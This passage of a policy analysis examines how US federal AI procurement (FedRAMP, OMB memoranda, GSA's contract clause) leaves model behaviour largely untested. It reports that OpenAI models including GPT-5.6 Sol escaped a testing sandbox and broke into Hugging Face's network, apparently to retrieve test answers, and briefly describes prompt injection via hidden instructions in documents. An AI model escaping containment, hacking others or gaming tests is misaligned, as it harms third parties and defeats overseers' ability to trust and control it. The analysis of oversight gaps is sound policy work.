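- It can meet the requirements for a 20x authorisation within two months of getting priority.

None of these five criteria concerns how the model behaves, so a chatbot that readily gave instructions for making a bomb could meet all of them. The data rule comes closest to addressing behavior, because it limits what a model could reveal after training on an agency's files, but it governs where information goes.

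The criteria only decide which companies FedRAMP reviews first, and a service with priority still has to pass the security review. But companies badly wanted priority, so they would have had a strong reason to agree if FedRAMP had asked them to submit their existing safety test results to get it.

The Schedule criterion also means that two of the government's checks depend on each other. FedRAMP gives priority only to services on the Schedule, yet Washington Technology's *GSA, Perplexity ink first direct-to-government OneGov deal* (2025) reports that Perplexity joined the 20x pilot partly to get onto the Schedule quickly. GSA (2025) also credited the pilot with streamlining Perplexity's direct deal. Nextgov/FCW has since reported that companies must be FedRAMP certified to take part in OneGov, although OpenAI signed its $1 deal months before it was certified.

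This arrangement could mislead busy officials. A contracting officer who sees that FedRAMP is reviewing a chatbot may assume that FedRAMP is testing the model, while a FedRAMP reviewer may assume that GSA tested it before listing the product. GSA's publicity for the priority scheme did little to prevent this confusion. One GSA official accurately described the tools as vetted against "FedRAMP's security standards", but Josh Gruenbaum called them "trusted AI tools", which most people would take to mean more than meeting security standards.

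### How ChatGPT and Perplexity got through

FedRAMP put ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, on the priority list on 2 September 2025. OpenAI planned to finish the 20x review at the low level by early November, but a government shutdown from the start of October until 12 November probably delayed the review. FedRAMP lists the certification date as 9 January 2026, about four months after ChatGPT Enterprise received priority.

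OpenAI reached the moderate level soon afterwards. In its announcement of 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) described months of work on security indicators, evidence and review cycles, and told agencies they could now use its most powerful models, including GPT-5.5. It mentioned no government test of GPT-5.5, but acknowledged that each agency would have to make its own authorisation decision.

FedRAMP's listing for ChatGPT shows a single agency authorisation. The true number may be higher, because FedRAMP has admitted that it lacks the data to show how widely agencies use pilot-certified products.

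By November 2026, the certified service included chat, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and tools for automating tasks, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*. OpenAI left out some features, such as live web browsing; the service searches stored copies of web pages instead. OpenAI lists all the "flagship" GPT models that it sells commercially through its API as available in the service, so the list changes whenever it launches a new flagship.

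Perplexity took a similar path. In November 2025 it became the second AI service to receive priority. FedRAMP's spring 2026 listing, *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform*, shows it certified at Class B as of 1 February 2026. In November 2026 FedRAMP celebrated Perplexity's Class C certification, the first to comply fully with the new rules. GSA and the Department of Agriculture can now use the service. At that point ChatGPT still had only its pilot certification, and Anthropic had just begun the process, more than a year after GSA listed Claude on the Schedule.

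### What happens when a provider adds a new model

FedRAMP certifies a service, but the models inside it keep changing. Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), the provider classifies each change, and the notice agencies get depends on that classification.

| Type of change | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Ordinary software patches | No formal notice |
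| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services | Notify agencies within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Adding an AI feature that uses federal data in a new way, such as training on it | Notify agencies 30 and 10 business days before starting, and again afterwards |
| Change of class | Moving from Class B to Class C | Undergo a new assessment |

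A provider can therefore put a new model in front of federal employees first and tell their agency up to two weeks later.

FedRAMP used to require providers to ask permission before making significant changes, a procedure it called a "devastating bottleneck" when it proposed the new system in 2025. It tried out notifications in the 20x pilots and then offered them to Rev5 providers as well. FedRAMP argued in *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) that the old procedure had been one of the main reasons companies built separate government versions of their products. This complaint is fair, because government versions tend to lag behind, and an agency using last year's model may have one that is easier to trick.

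Before the switch, agency officials had to approve a change and could ask for test results first. Now they read about it afterwards and have little leverage. But the old procedure was also a security review, so an official would have had to think to ask about the model's behaviour.

### GPT-5.6 and the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026, after a Trump administration review that was separate from FedRAMP (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*). OpenAI intends Sol, the most advanced of the model's three versions, for uses including software, biology and cybersecurity work.

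Federal customers got OpenAI's new models one day after the public, according to a company spokesperson cited in Nextgov/FCW's early August report, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*. Agencies could have been using the models since 10 July. OpenAI supplied them under its existing certification. The Department of Health and Human Services made several of them, including Sol, available to all its staff in late July.

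Sol had meanwhile been among a group of OpenAI models that escaped from a restricted testing environment and broke into parts of the network of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers. The models exploited previously unknown flaws and retrieved the solutions to the test, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026). They seem to have broken in to cheat. Nextgov/FCW reports that the federal launch came weeks after the attack.

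FedRAMP's rules required little of OpenAI at this point. ChatGPT held a pilot certification, and OpenAI could also have adopted the Consolidated Rules early, from 4 July. Both sets classify the change the same way, because the pilot version, FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications* (2025), also gives adding a model as an example of an adaptive change. If OpenAI finished the change on 10 July, it had until 24 July to notify agencies. It presumably sent a notice, since it had said in April that it would use the notification process to expand the service.

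The notice must describe the change, the reason for it and its effect on customers, and analyse the business or security impact. It must also summarise any new risks the provider has identified as a result of the change. A cautious provider would surely mention that the new model had broken into another company's network, but one that read the requirement more literally might leave this out, reasoning that the attack started in a test environment and threatened Hugging Face's data, not the government's.

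FedRAMP's own example clearly suggests that GPT-5.6 was not a transformative change, and OpenAI was entitled to follow it. One could still argue that it was, because one of FedRAMP's tests is whether a change "alters the service risk profile". A model that can find unknown flaws and break into a network arguably does, especially in a service that includes a coding agent. If OpenAI had accepted this argument and given notice when it first unveiled the models in late June, it could not have started adding them to the federal service until about the second week of August, when agencies would already have known about the attack.

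FedRAMP's rules did not require any agency to reassess the service. The pilot rules allow most changes without advance approval, and agency officials who authorise a service are "expected to account for the risk of cloud service providers making changes". An official who signed an authority to operate for ChatGPT in the spring had thus accepted the risk of a model that OpenAI had not yet announced. The pilot rules let agencies opt out of transformative changes where feasible, but not adaptive ones, and the 2026 change rules include no opt-out for either.

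An agency could still have acted on its own, for example by withdrawing the service's authority to operate. The gap of about two weeks between OpenAI's launch and the release at Health and Human Services suggests that someone there may have made a deliberate decision, perhaps after testing the models, although a slow rollout would look the same from outside. An agency may also have duties outside FedRAMP. OMB has its own rules on AI, and the contract clause GSA issued that autumn includes a seven-day notice requirement.

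FedRAMP's one stronger power is to make a provider seek approval before changes, but it can do this only as part of a formal corrective action plan or another agreement. Its director, Pete Waterman, responded to the attack at a conference on 23 July. He told companies that could not fix dangerous vulnerabilities quickly, "I don't want you in the federal marketplace". His concern about how fast vendors repair their systems was sensible after such an attack, but it does not help an agency decide whether to give its staff the model that carried out the attack.

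### Whether FedRAMP should be looking at models

FedRAMP has good reason to limit itself to security, which is its job under OMB's memo. Waterman told FedRAMP's board in December 2025 that agencies needed secure AI services and enough information to assess "their particular use cases". An assessor who can find misconfigured storage may know nothing about nerve agents. If FedRAMP also had to approve every new model's behaviour, it could easily recreate the delays it has spent two years removing.

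This defence works well for use-case evaluations, which depend on each agency's own work. It is weaker for model-level evaluations, because agencies could share the results of a model test just as they share a security review. Leaving model tests to each agency therefore makes little sense, though FedRAMP doesn't have to be the one to run them.

FedRAMP's rules include a few security provisions made for AI, such as the data separation criterion and the treatment of training on federal data as a transformative change. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which maintains the catalogue of controls behind Rev5, went further in August 2025 by proposing a series of "overlays" for AI systems. An overlay adapts the existing controls to one kind of technology, and the institute proposed separate ones for generative AI, AI agents and model developers.

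Such overlays could make security assessments of chatbots much more useful. An assessor might check whether a hidden instruction in a claimant's letter can make a chatbot send an email without anyone's approval. But the chatbot could pass that check and still give dangerous answers to an employee who disguises the request.

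## Rules that tie testing to the use of AI

GSA's catalogue review and FedRAMP's security review both leave the buying agency to find out how a model behaves. In three memoranda, OMB tells agencies how to do this. How much testing OMB requires depends mostly on how the agency plans to use the AI.

### The three memoranda

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually cited as M-25-21, governs how agencies use AI, whether they build or buy it. OMB issued it on 3 April 2025 alongside M-25-22, the acquisition memo that tells agencies to test products on offer where practicable. The two memos have similar exemptions for national security systems and the intelligence agencies.

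The memoranda bind agencies, not vendors, so a company has to cooperate with testing only if a contract term, such as GSA's new AI clause, requires it. Friedler (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, calls such documents "intermediate instruments", which turn broad principles into procedures that officials can follow.

OMB added M-26-04 in December 2025 to carry out President Trump's order against "woke AI". The memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires agencies to write two principles into their contracts for large language models. A model should answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty, and it should be politically neutral. These requirements apply to any language model an agency buys, for any purpose. They also apply to individual orders, so an agency that ordered ChatGPT in January 2026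 had to include them even though GSA had listed the product in August 2025.

The agency must get enough information from the vendor to judge whether the model follows the two principles. At a minimum, it asks for the acceptable use policy, user guides, a way to report bad outputs, and a model, system or data card. The cards are the developer's own summaries and often describe risks and test scores. An agency can ask for more, including bias test results and the system prompt. A buyer of Grok would have had good reason to ask for the prompt, since one line added to it apparently set off the model's pro-Hitler posts.

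Hickok (2026) criticised M-26-04 for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Both criticisms are fair. An agency does not have to run the model itself, and it can leave an existing contract unchanged until it next extends it if changing it sooner is impracticable.

OMB appears not to have amended any of the three by early December 2026, and other agencies were still applying the high-impact rules in August and September of that year. M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

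### Deciding whether a use is high-impact

Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, among other things, a person's civil rights, access to services such as housing or credit, human health and safety, critical infrastructure, or sensitive government property.

OMB also lists 15 categories of AI use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, hiring federal employees, deciding claims for benefits, and detecting benefit fraud. The presumption applies only where the AI is a principal basis for what the agency does. If an official thinks a listed use does not meet the definition, they must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule them. The agency must then publish a summary of the decision.

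Much of the argument is about what counts as "a principal basis". The Biden administration's broader test covered AI that controlled or significantly influenced an outcome. In a footnote to M-25-22, OMB paraphrases "a principal basis" as "the primary basis". A decision can have several principal bases but only one primary basis, so an official who relied on the footnote would exempt more uses.

Sorelle Friedler, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, thinks the phrase confuses some officials and gives others a loophole. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, she would find it much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Her question is easier to answer, but it would cover many trivial uses.

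In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact if an official "independently reviews supporting data, evaluates the decisional logic" and then adopts the result. The office's chief information officer said some agencies had been "overly cautious", according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to the hiring advice, pointing out that an AI summary or recommendation could strongly affect who gets a job and still be exempt from the safeguards for high-impact AI.

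OMB says a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. The personnel office tried to respect this by arguing that the official's own review justifies the decision, so the AI's output isn't a principal basis for it. That works if the official reviews the applications themselves. But an official with 300 applications and a ranked list would be tempted to read only the top ten, in which case the AI has in effect rejected the other 290.

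Some agencies may not have the staff for such reviews. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at the Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts. He wanted AI agents to have minimal privileges and be continuously monitored instead. He was not talking about hiring, but an agency in that position should be cautious about claiming that careful human review makes testing unnecessary.

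### What the high-impact label requires

Before deploying a high-impact use of AI, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the results it expects in real work. OMB expected that agencies would often lack access to a vendor's model or source code. Agencies without that access must use another method, such as sending questions to the service and studying the answers, or giving the vendor test data and getting results back.

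The agency also writes an impact assessment. This covers:

- the purpose of the AI and its expected benefit
- the quality of the data and the capability of the model
- possible effects on privacy and civil rights
- costs
- when the agency will reassess the system

Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment and records any concerns. An official then signs to accept the risk.

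After deployment, the agency must keep testing and have people periodically review the AI, where feasible, to catch harmful effects and changes to the system. It must also train the staff who operate the AI, provide suitable human oversight, and take feedback from users and the public. People affected by a decision should be able to get a timely human review and appeal where appropriate.

These rules cover model updates better than the acquisition memo does. In the impact assessment, the agency must state what it will retest after a "significant modification", which OMB defines as a change that makes earlier evaluations misleading. Replacing the model in an existing chatbot could easily qualify. But the agency can't retest until it knows about the change, and FedRAMP's rules let a provider report a new model up to ten business days after adding it.

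Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices for their high-impact uses, and had to stop any use that did not comply. M-25-21 has no procedure for extending the deadline, but agencies can avoid the requirements in two ways.

The chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer cannot delegate this decision, and must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and publish a summary.

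A pilot of limited size and length is also exempt if the chief AI officer certifies it and the agency tracks that certification centrally. People who deal with the AI should be able to opt out where possible, and the agency should still follow the normal practices where practicable. OMB does not say how small or short a pilot has to be.

### Who tests, and whether vendor evidence is enough

The agency is responsible for testing, and OMB does not require anyone outside the agency to check the results. The internal reviewer examines the impact assessment and may never use the model.

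An agency can satisfy M-26-04, which is mainly about documents, with vendor evidence alone. That evidence is less adequate for a high-impact use. A system card might report that a model scores well on medical or legal exams, but the agency needs to know whether the model misreads the agency's forms. The vendor may test for this using data the agency supplies.

OMB wants agencies to hide their independent test data from vendors, so an agency that gives a vendor its only test cases before deployment cannot use them for a blind test later. The agency would do better to divide its cases at the start and hold some back. OMB also requires that contracts set out how the vendor tests and do not stop an agency from sharing the results internally. This helps a second office in the same department, but the requirement does not cover sharing with other agencies.

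Many agencies would struggle to design such a test. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports that officials at some agencies had difficulty getting data scientists and other experts to evaluate vendors' proposals. The agencies also didn't regularly collect lessons from their AI purchases. Since the start of 2025, the government has advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly require AI expertise, compared with 318 AI-related jobs in 2024 alone, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

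FAS found that agencies and vendors had difficulty telling when in a purchase the risk assessments should happen. OMB now asks for a first guess about high-impact uses during planning and a full assessment before deployment. The first guess is difficult to make for a general chatbot.

### One chatbot in two jobs

Suppose the benefits office buys a chatbot in the spring of 2026 to help staff draft emails that announce meetings and answer routine questions. A person reads each email before sending it. This use is not high-impact because the chatbot's output is not a principal basis for any decision about a claimant.

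In the autumn, a manager proposes that the same chatbot read new claims and sort them into "likely eligible" and "likely ineligible". The model and the contract stay the same, but deciding benefit claims is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact.

| Duty | Drafting emails | Screening claims |
|---|---|---|
| Get the vendor's documents about the model | Yes | Yes |
| Try the product while comparing offers | Where practicable | Where practicable, if there is a new purchase |
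| Test it on the task before deployment | No | Yes |
| Write an impact assessment | No | Yes |
| Offer claimants human review and appeal | No | Yes, where appropriate |
| Test for dangerous capabilities or resistance to misuse | Not required | Not required |

For the second job, the office might give the chatbot 1,000 old claims that experienced staff have already decided correctly, without the decisions, and count its errors. If the chatbot rejected 2% of valid claims overall but 15% of those with handwritten medical notes, the office would have found a serious fault that the vendor probably could not have found. It could then fix the process, keep claims with handwritten notes away from the chatbot, or drop the idea.

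The office's contract may be inadequate. OMB requires contracts to secure compliance with the high-impact practices, but a contracting officer buying an email assistant might not have asked for the access or documentation needed for that testing. The office would then have to negotiate for them with a vendor whose product its staff already use every day.

The office could also avoid most of this work. The manager could say that caseworkers make every decision and the chatbot only sorts the claims. If the chief AI officer accepted this, the office could go ahead without testing the chatbot on old claims.

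Agencies usually adopt general chatbots for drafting and summarising. Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, said that in 2025 more than three quarters of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act reported giving at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees, according to FedScoop. An agency can do this without a model-level evaluation because general office help does not trigger the high-impact rules, and M-26-04 asks for documents about truthfulness and neutrality. The only remaining opportunity for such an evaluation is the trial during the purchase, and OMB doesn't tell agencies to look for dangerous capabilities during that trial.

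The presumed list includes the design and use of hazardous chemicals and biological agents. That entry would cover a government laboratory that relied on a chatbot to plan how to handle a toxin. If an employee at a benefits office secretly asked the same chatbot how to make one, the entry would not apply, because the agency never meant to act on the answer.

### What inventories and audits show

Every agency except the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies must publish a yearly inventory of its AI uses. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses. Brookings calculated a 69% rise from 2024, while Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reported 105%. The difference seems to come from the totals used for 2024. Government Executive used 1,757, whereas ExecutiveGov's *OMB’s latest inventory shows rapid growth in federal AI use* gives about 2,133.

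Some of the growth comes only from better reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 uses to 425, mainly because the agency began to include research projects. But generative AI had already been spreading quickly. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) counted 282 such uses at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 32 in 2023.

Agencies classified 445 uses as high-impact in 2025, or about 12% of the total. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 215 of them. In 2024, agencies flagged 351 uses, or 16.5%, under the Biden administration's categories. NASA's research projects probably explain part of the drop in share.

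Brookings matched over 1,000 uses across the two years and found that, of those previously in the stricter category, agencies had kept 175 there and removed 32. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and the downgrades included tools for triaging threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of the downgrades, agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Agencies also moved eight uses into the stricter category.

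Another 110 uses fell into categories presumed to be high-impact, but agencies ruled that they were not. FedScoop reported that several agencies changed their inventories around the April 2026 deadline, some adding detail and others removing the high-impact label. Some removals may have been honest corrections. NASA, for instance, said it examined three possible high-impact uses and found that they did not meet the criteria. But an agency that removes a label just before the deadline also avoids finishing the testing.

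According to Brookings, the inventory lacked some of the required information about safeguards for more than 85% of the high-impact uses that agencies had deployed. The figure is worrying, but it measures reporting, and an agency could have tested a tool properly without filling in every field. Agencies may also have filled some of the gaps since.

OMB requires agencies to publish a summary of each waiver, but FedScoop's account of the inventory gives no total for waivers. Without a total, it is hard to tell whether agencies rarely need waivers or find it easier to decide that a use isn't high-impact. The 110 exclusions make the second explanation plausible.

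Auditors have found problems that the public inventory would not reveal. The Small Business Administration's inspector general reported in September 2026 that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses and had not convened its AI governance board. The inspector general also examined a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans, which the agency had left out of its inventory. The agency had signed a $300,000 deal with the data company Palantir in January for a fraud prevention pilot. The model in the loan pilot might flag people's loans as fraudulent. Managers said this use was not high-impact, but the inspector general disagreed (FedScoop, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, 2026).

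The inspector general's argument is stronger, since OMB's presumed list includes loans and the detection of fraud against government services. The managers might have had a stronger case under the pilot exemption, but that would have required the chief AI officer's certification. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had already found in May that the same agency did not consistently report its AI uses.

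Outsiders cannot see many of the government's uses of AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March report on the IRS, counted 126 active AI uses, of which 65 were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research. Schneier complains in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* that most published descriptions are a single sentence and that agencies apply the high-impact label inconsistently.

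### Whether tests should follow the use

There is a good case for OMB's approach. A wrong answer about a disability claim can leave someone without money for rent, so an agency with two people who can test AI should have them work on claims rather than meeting invitations, where a mistake wastes a few minutes. Canada, too, scales its safeguards to the impact of each use. Tests on the agency's own files can also reveal faults, such as trouble with handwritten notes, that even an excellent laboratory would miss.

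This approach does not work well for hazards that come with the model. If a chatbot obeys hidden instructions in the documents it reads, it will do so whether it is drafting emails or screening claims. An email assistant with access to staff mailboxes could send out confidential files, yet the agency would class it as low-impact because it doesn't decide anything. OMB's list of AI risks includes adversarial manipulation and outputs that help people do deliberate harm, but agencies have to test for these risks, if at all, only after a use has qualified as high-impact.

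Defenders of OMB could make a strong case that government purchasing adds little to the danger of weapons advice, since anyone who wants a chatbot's help with a nerve agent can try the public version. The argument is much weaker for models that can act on federal systems. A coding agent built on a model that has already broken into another company's network is more dangerous if it has access to benefit claimants' records.

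The use-based approach also leaves gaps in testing when many offices use the same product. Agencies reported 102 uses that ran on some version of Microsoft's Copilot, according to Government Executive. Each office could test its own task carefully without anyone checking whether Copilot gives dangerous help when the request is disguised. A shared test would fill this gap, and OMB already tells agencies to reuse each other's assessments of AI performance.

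M-26-04 makes it harder to argue that rules must depend on how an agency uses AI. OMB decided that political bias matters in every language model an agency buys, and it applied the requirement to the model itself. It could do the same for resistance to misuse. In a footnote, OMB also allows agencies to use the documents they collect to compare vendors more broadly if the solicitation includes suitable criteria. An agency could therefore start comparing developers' published safety results now, although it would be relying on tests that the developers chose and ran.

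## What GSA's language model clause lets the government test

An agency can run its own tests on a hosted model only if the vendor gives it access. In 2026 GSA wrote a contract clause, 552.239-7001, that secures this access for language models that agencies buy through GSA contracts. Most of the clause is about protecting government data, but it also gives the government the right, though not the obligation, to test a model for bias, truthfulness and safety.

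### Three versions

GSA published the first draft on 6 March 2026, shortly after agencies were ordered to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. It gave companies two weeks to comment and planned to add the clause to every new and existing Schedule contract through its next "mass modification" (Venable, *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI*, 2026). Companies objected, and GSA delayed the rollout and allowed more time for comments (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026).

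GSA released the second draft on 17 June, with comments due by 3 August. It issued the final wording as a class deviation at the end of September, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contracting officers could use it immediately and had to use it from 19 October. GSA still plans a formal rulemaking, so the wording may change again.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Autumn clause |
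|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Any for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | Those where a language model processes government data, except common commercial products | Government purchases where a language model is a material feature, including document tools |
| Suspending use | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Vendor's share of shutdown costs | All reasonable costs | Up to a percentage that the contracting officer fills in | Up to 25% of the affected order |
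| Other companies covered | Any that provide, operate or license the AI | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| Political neutrality | "Unbiased AI Principles" | "Unbiased AI Principles" | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |

### When the clause applies

The autumn clause covers chatbots, AI agents and office tools in which a language model is a material feature, if government data goes into the model or comes out of it. The clause does not apply if only the contractor uses the model, on its own internal systems, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The March draft would have covered a facial recognition tool with no language model, but the autumn clause does not.

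GSA's June draft exempted language models inside common commercial products, such as word processors (PolicyRisk, *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations*, 2026). In the autumn, GSA widened the government's right to test by expressly covering document and productivity tools. OMB's acquisition memo still exempts such products, so an agency that buys office software with a built-in assistant may not have to test the assistant while comparing offers, but it can do so afterwards.

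### Testing the system that staff use

Under the clause, as Will quotes it, the government "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments of the LLM". These can cover bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else the government chooses. This is broad enough to allow a model-level evaluation. For example, the benefits office could send its chatbot 500 disguised requests for help with a nerve agent and count how often it complied.

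*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) points out that the government can test the system as the vendor has deployed and configured it for government users. This is valuable because a developer's published scores may come from a version with different filters or a different system prompt. But a vendor could argue that the clause does not cover tests like those GSA ran on Grok without a system prompt or with a hostile one, because no agency has deployed the model that way.

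Automated testing lets an agency rerun a fixed set of questions every month at little cost and compare the results, but a person who changes tactics in the middle of a conversation may find faults that the fixed set misses. The clause doesn't stop an agency's staff from trying this by hand. However, because the right it reserves is for "automated" testing, it doesn't clearly protect them if the vendor's terms of use forbid attempts to get around its safeguards.

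Under GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the contractor "must provide tools and interfaces" for the government's benchmarks. According to Zava, the autumn clause requires only best efforts. This weakens testing, though probably not much for ChatGPT or Claude, which already have programming interfaces. It could matter more for the office tools that GSA added, since an assistant inside a word processor may have no interface that a tester's script can use.

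GSA also planned to keep its test questions secret. The March draft classed the government's benchmarks and test data as government data, which vendors may not use for training. Alston & Bird reported that the benchmarks remained undisclosed in the June draft. Secrecy makes sense because a vendor that had seen the questions could train its model to answer them.

### Warnings about changes

A vendor has seven calendar days to tell the government about a material change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes the model less truthful or less capable at its work. The vendor must describe the change and its purpose, how it evaluated the change, and any harm it found. The March draft covered "any AI service change" with these effects. Now the change itself must also be material, which gives a vendor one more reason to decide that it need not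 report.

As Zava notes, the seven days start when the vendor identifies the problem. Agencies may therefore get no advance warning, and they may get no report at all if the vendor never checks. For example, if a vendor updates a model on 1 March and discovers on 20 April that it has become easier to trick, the vendor has until 27 April to report this. By then, staff will have used the weaker model for up to eight weeks.

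The notice requirement also doesn't clearly cover a model that becomes more dangerous because it is more capable. If the clause had applied to ChatGPT in July 2026, OpenAI could have reasoned that GPT-5.6's guardrails were at least as strong as the previous model's and sent no notice about the attack on Hugging Face. An agency could reply that a model which breaks out of a test environment has weaker behavioural constraints, but the agency would first have to learn of the attack.

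The clause is more helpful when a vendor retires a model. Before discontinuing or replacing a model, the vendor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use it alongside its successor for at least 30 days if the change is a major version, or 15 days if it is a minor one. The benefits office could run the same past claims through both models and compare the errors. This overlap is the clause's best opportunity for testing, but a vendor doesn't have to offer it when adding a new model and keeping the old one running.

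An agency that buys through a reseller gets less, because if another company controls the retirement date, the contractor only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and use best efforts to arrange access to the successor. Zava gives the example of Anthropic, which told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. OpenAI planned to close its testing service, Evals, on the same day. An agency that had built its tests there would have had to move them, even if its chatbot stayed the same. Zava warns that an evaluation window is of little use to an agency without its own test suite.

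### Who pays when an agency stops using a model

GSA's clause now lets the government suspend a model at any time, including for reasons unrelated to safety. Under both drafts, a suspension lasted until the vendor had dealt with "performance issues", and a vendor might have argued that a model's help with weapons was not a performance issue. An agency that finds a model giving such help can now stop using it the same day.

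Ending the contract for cause is harder because the agency must first give the vendor written notice and a chance to fix the problem. GSA added this requirement in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). If the agency terminates, the vendor is liable for decommissioning costs only up to 25% of the affected order.

The vendor would owe at most $100,000 on a $400,000 order and 25 cents on a $1 order. The cost of retraining staff and rebuilding their work around another product does not fall with the price, so on the $1 order the agency would pay almost all of it. A very cheap chatbot could therefore be expensive to replace, and officials who know this have less reason to look for faults.

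### Which companies the clause binds

The prime contractor, which signs the contract with the government, is responsible for carrying out the clause. In June GSA wanted the duties to extend through the whole supply chain. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) says this would include developers "who may not be party to the prime contract". Nvidia's Bruce Andrews objected that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship".

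GSA largely adopted Nvidia's principle. The clause now covers a subcontractor only if it handles government data. This makes sense for data protection, because a company that never sees an agency's files can't leak them, but it works less well for testing. If a reseller sells a model that runs entirely on another company's cloud, the developer may never touch the agency's data and could fall outside the clause, even though the developer is the company most likely to know that an update has weakened the guardrails. The reseller would still owe the agency a seven-day notice, but it might not find out about the problem.

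The contractor must use best efforts to vet its subcontractors and report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued that integrators, which build services on other companies' models, cannot guarantee neutrality or disclosure for models they don't control. This is a fair objection to requiring guarantees, but a less persuasive reason not to ask the developer for information.

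### A right to test without a duty

GSA's clause gives agencies a right to test, so a vendor that refused access would break its contract, but the agency has no obligation to run any tests. The benefits office could comply fully with the clause without running a single question through its chatbot. If it had a duty to test, it would be at fault for not doing so, and an inspector general could demand to see the results. The Small Business Administration's inspector general was able to criticise the agency over high-impact AI because OMB had set requirements that it had not met.

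The March draft did not require a test before award, set a pass mark, name a tester, or require the government to publish results. Will and Zava describe none of these requirements in the autumn clause. A contract clause is a poor place to require a test before award, since it binds the vendor only once there is a contract.

The lack of a named tester may be the most serious of these gaps. In the March draft, "the Government" meant every body entitled to buy through GSA, so dozens of agencies would have had the same right to test, and each could have assumed that another was using it. GSA has its own safety team and gets help from CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests AI models, but the draft didn't assign the testing to either.

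The drafts did give vendors one limited duty to test. GSA's March draft would have required contractors to make commercial efforts at "regular evaluation of system outputs" against verified factual sources, and the June draft kept this requirement, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). The duty concerned factual accuracy, so a vendor could have met it without checking whether the model helps people make weapons. The autumn wording that Will quotes covers how the vendor designs, trains and configures the model and does not mention regular evaluation.

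OMB already requires agencies to test AI for high-impact uses, and the clause should help those that previously lacked the access to do so. The right to test has some value even when unused, because vendors may take more care if they expect the government to check. But they will expect this only if some agencies do test, and GAO has found that agencies struggle to get the experts they would need. For a chatbot that drafts emails, an official with a small budget could reasonably spend it on something other than testing, because nobody would ask for the results.

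### Contracts signed before the clause

GSA's new terms apply automatically only to solicitations issued on or after the effective date. According to *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), contracting officers may add them to an existing contract "with appropriate consideration". In contract law, consideration means something of value given in return, so a vendor could expect to receive something for accepting the clause.

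The main chatbot deals, including xAI's for Grok, all began before 19 October 2026. OpenAI's renewed deal could run for more than two years without the clause unless GSA used the new wording early or adds it later. An extension, such as the two Google has made, is a good time for GSA to ask for new terms because the vendor wants something too.

GSA intended to include the clause in Refresh 34, an update to the Schedule's standard terms planned for 6 November. If vendors accept the change, the update could bring the older Schedule contracts under the clause in one step. Orders that agencies had already placed might still need separate modifications.

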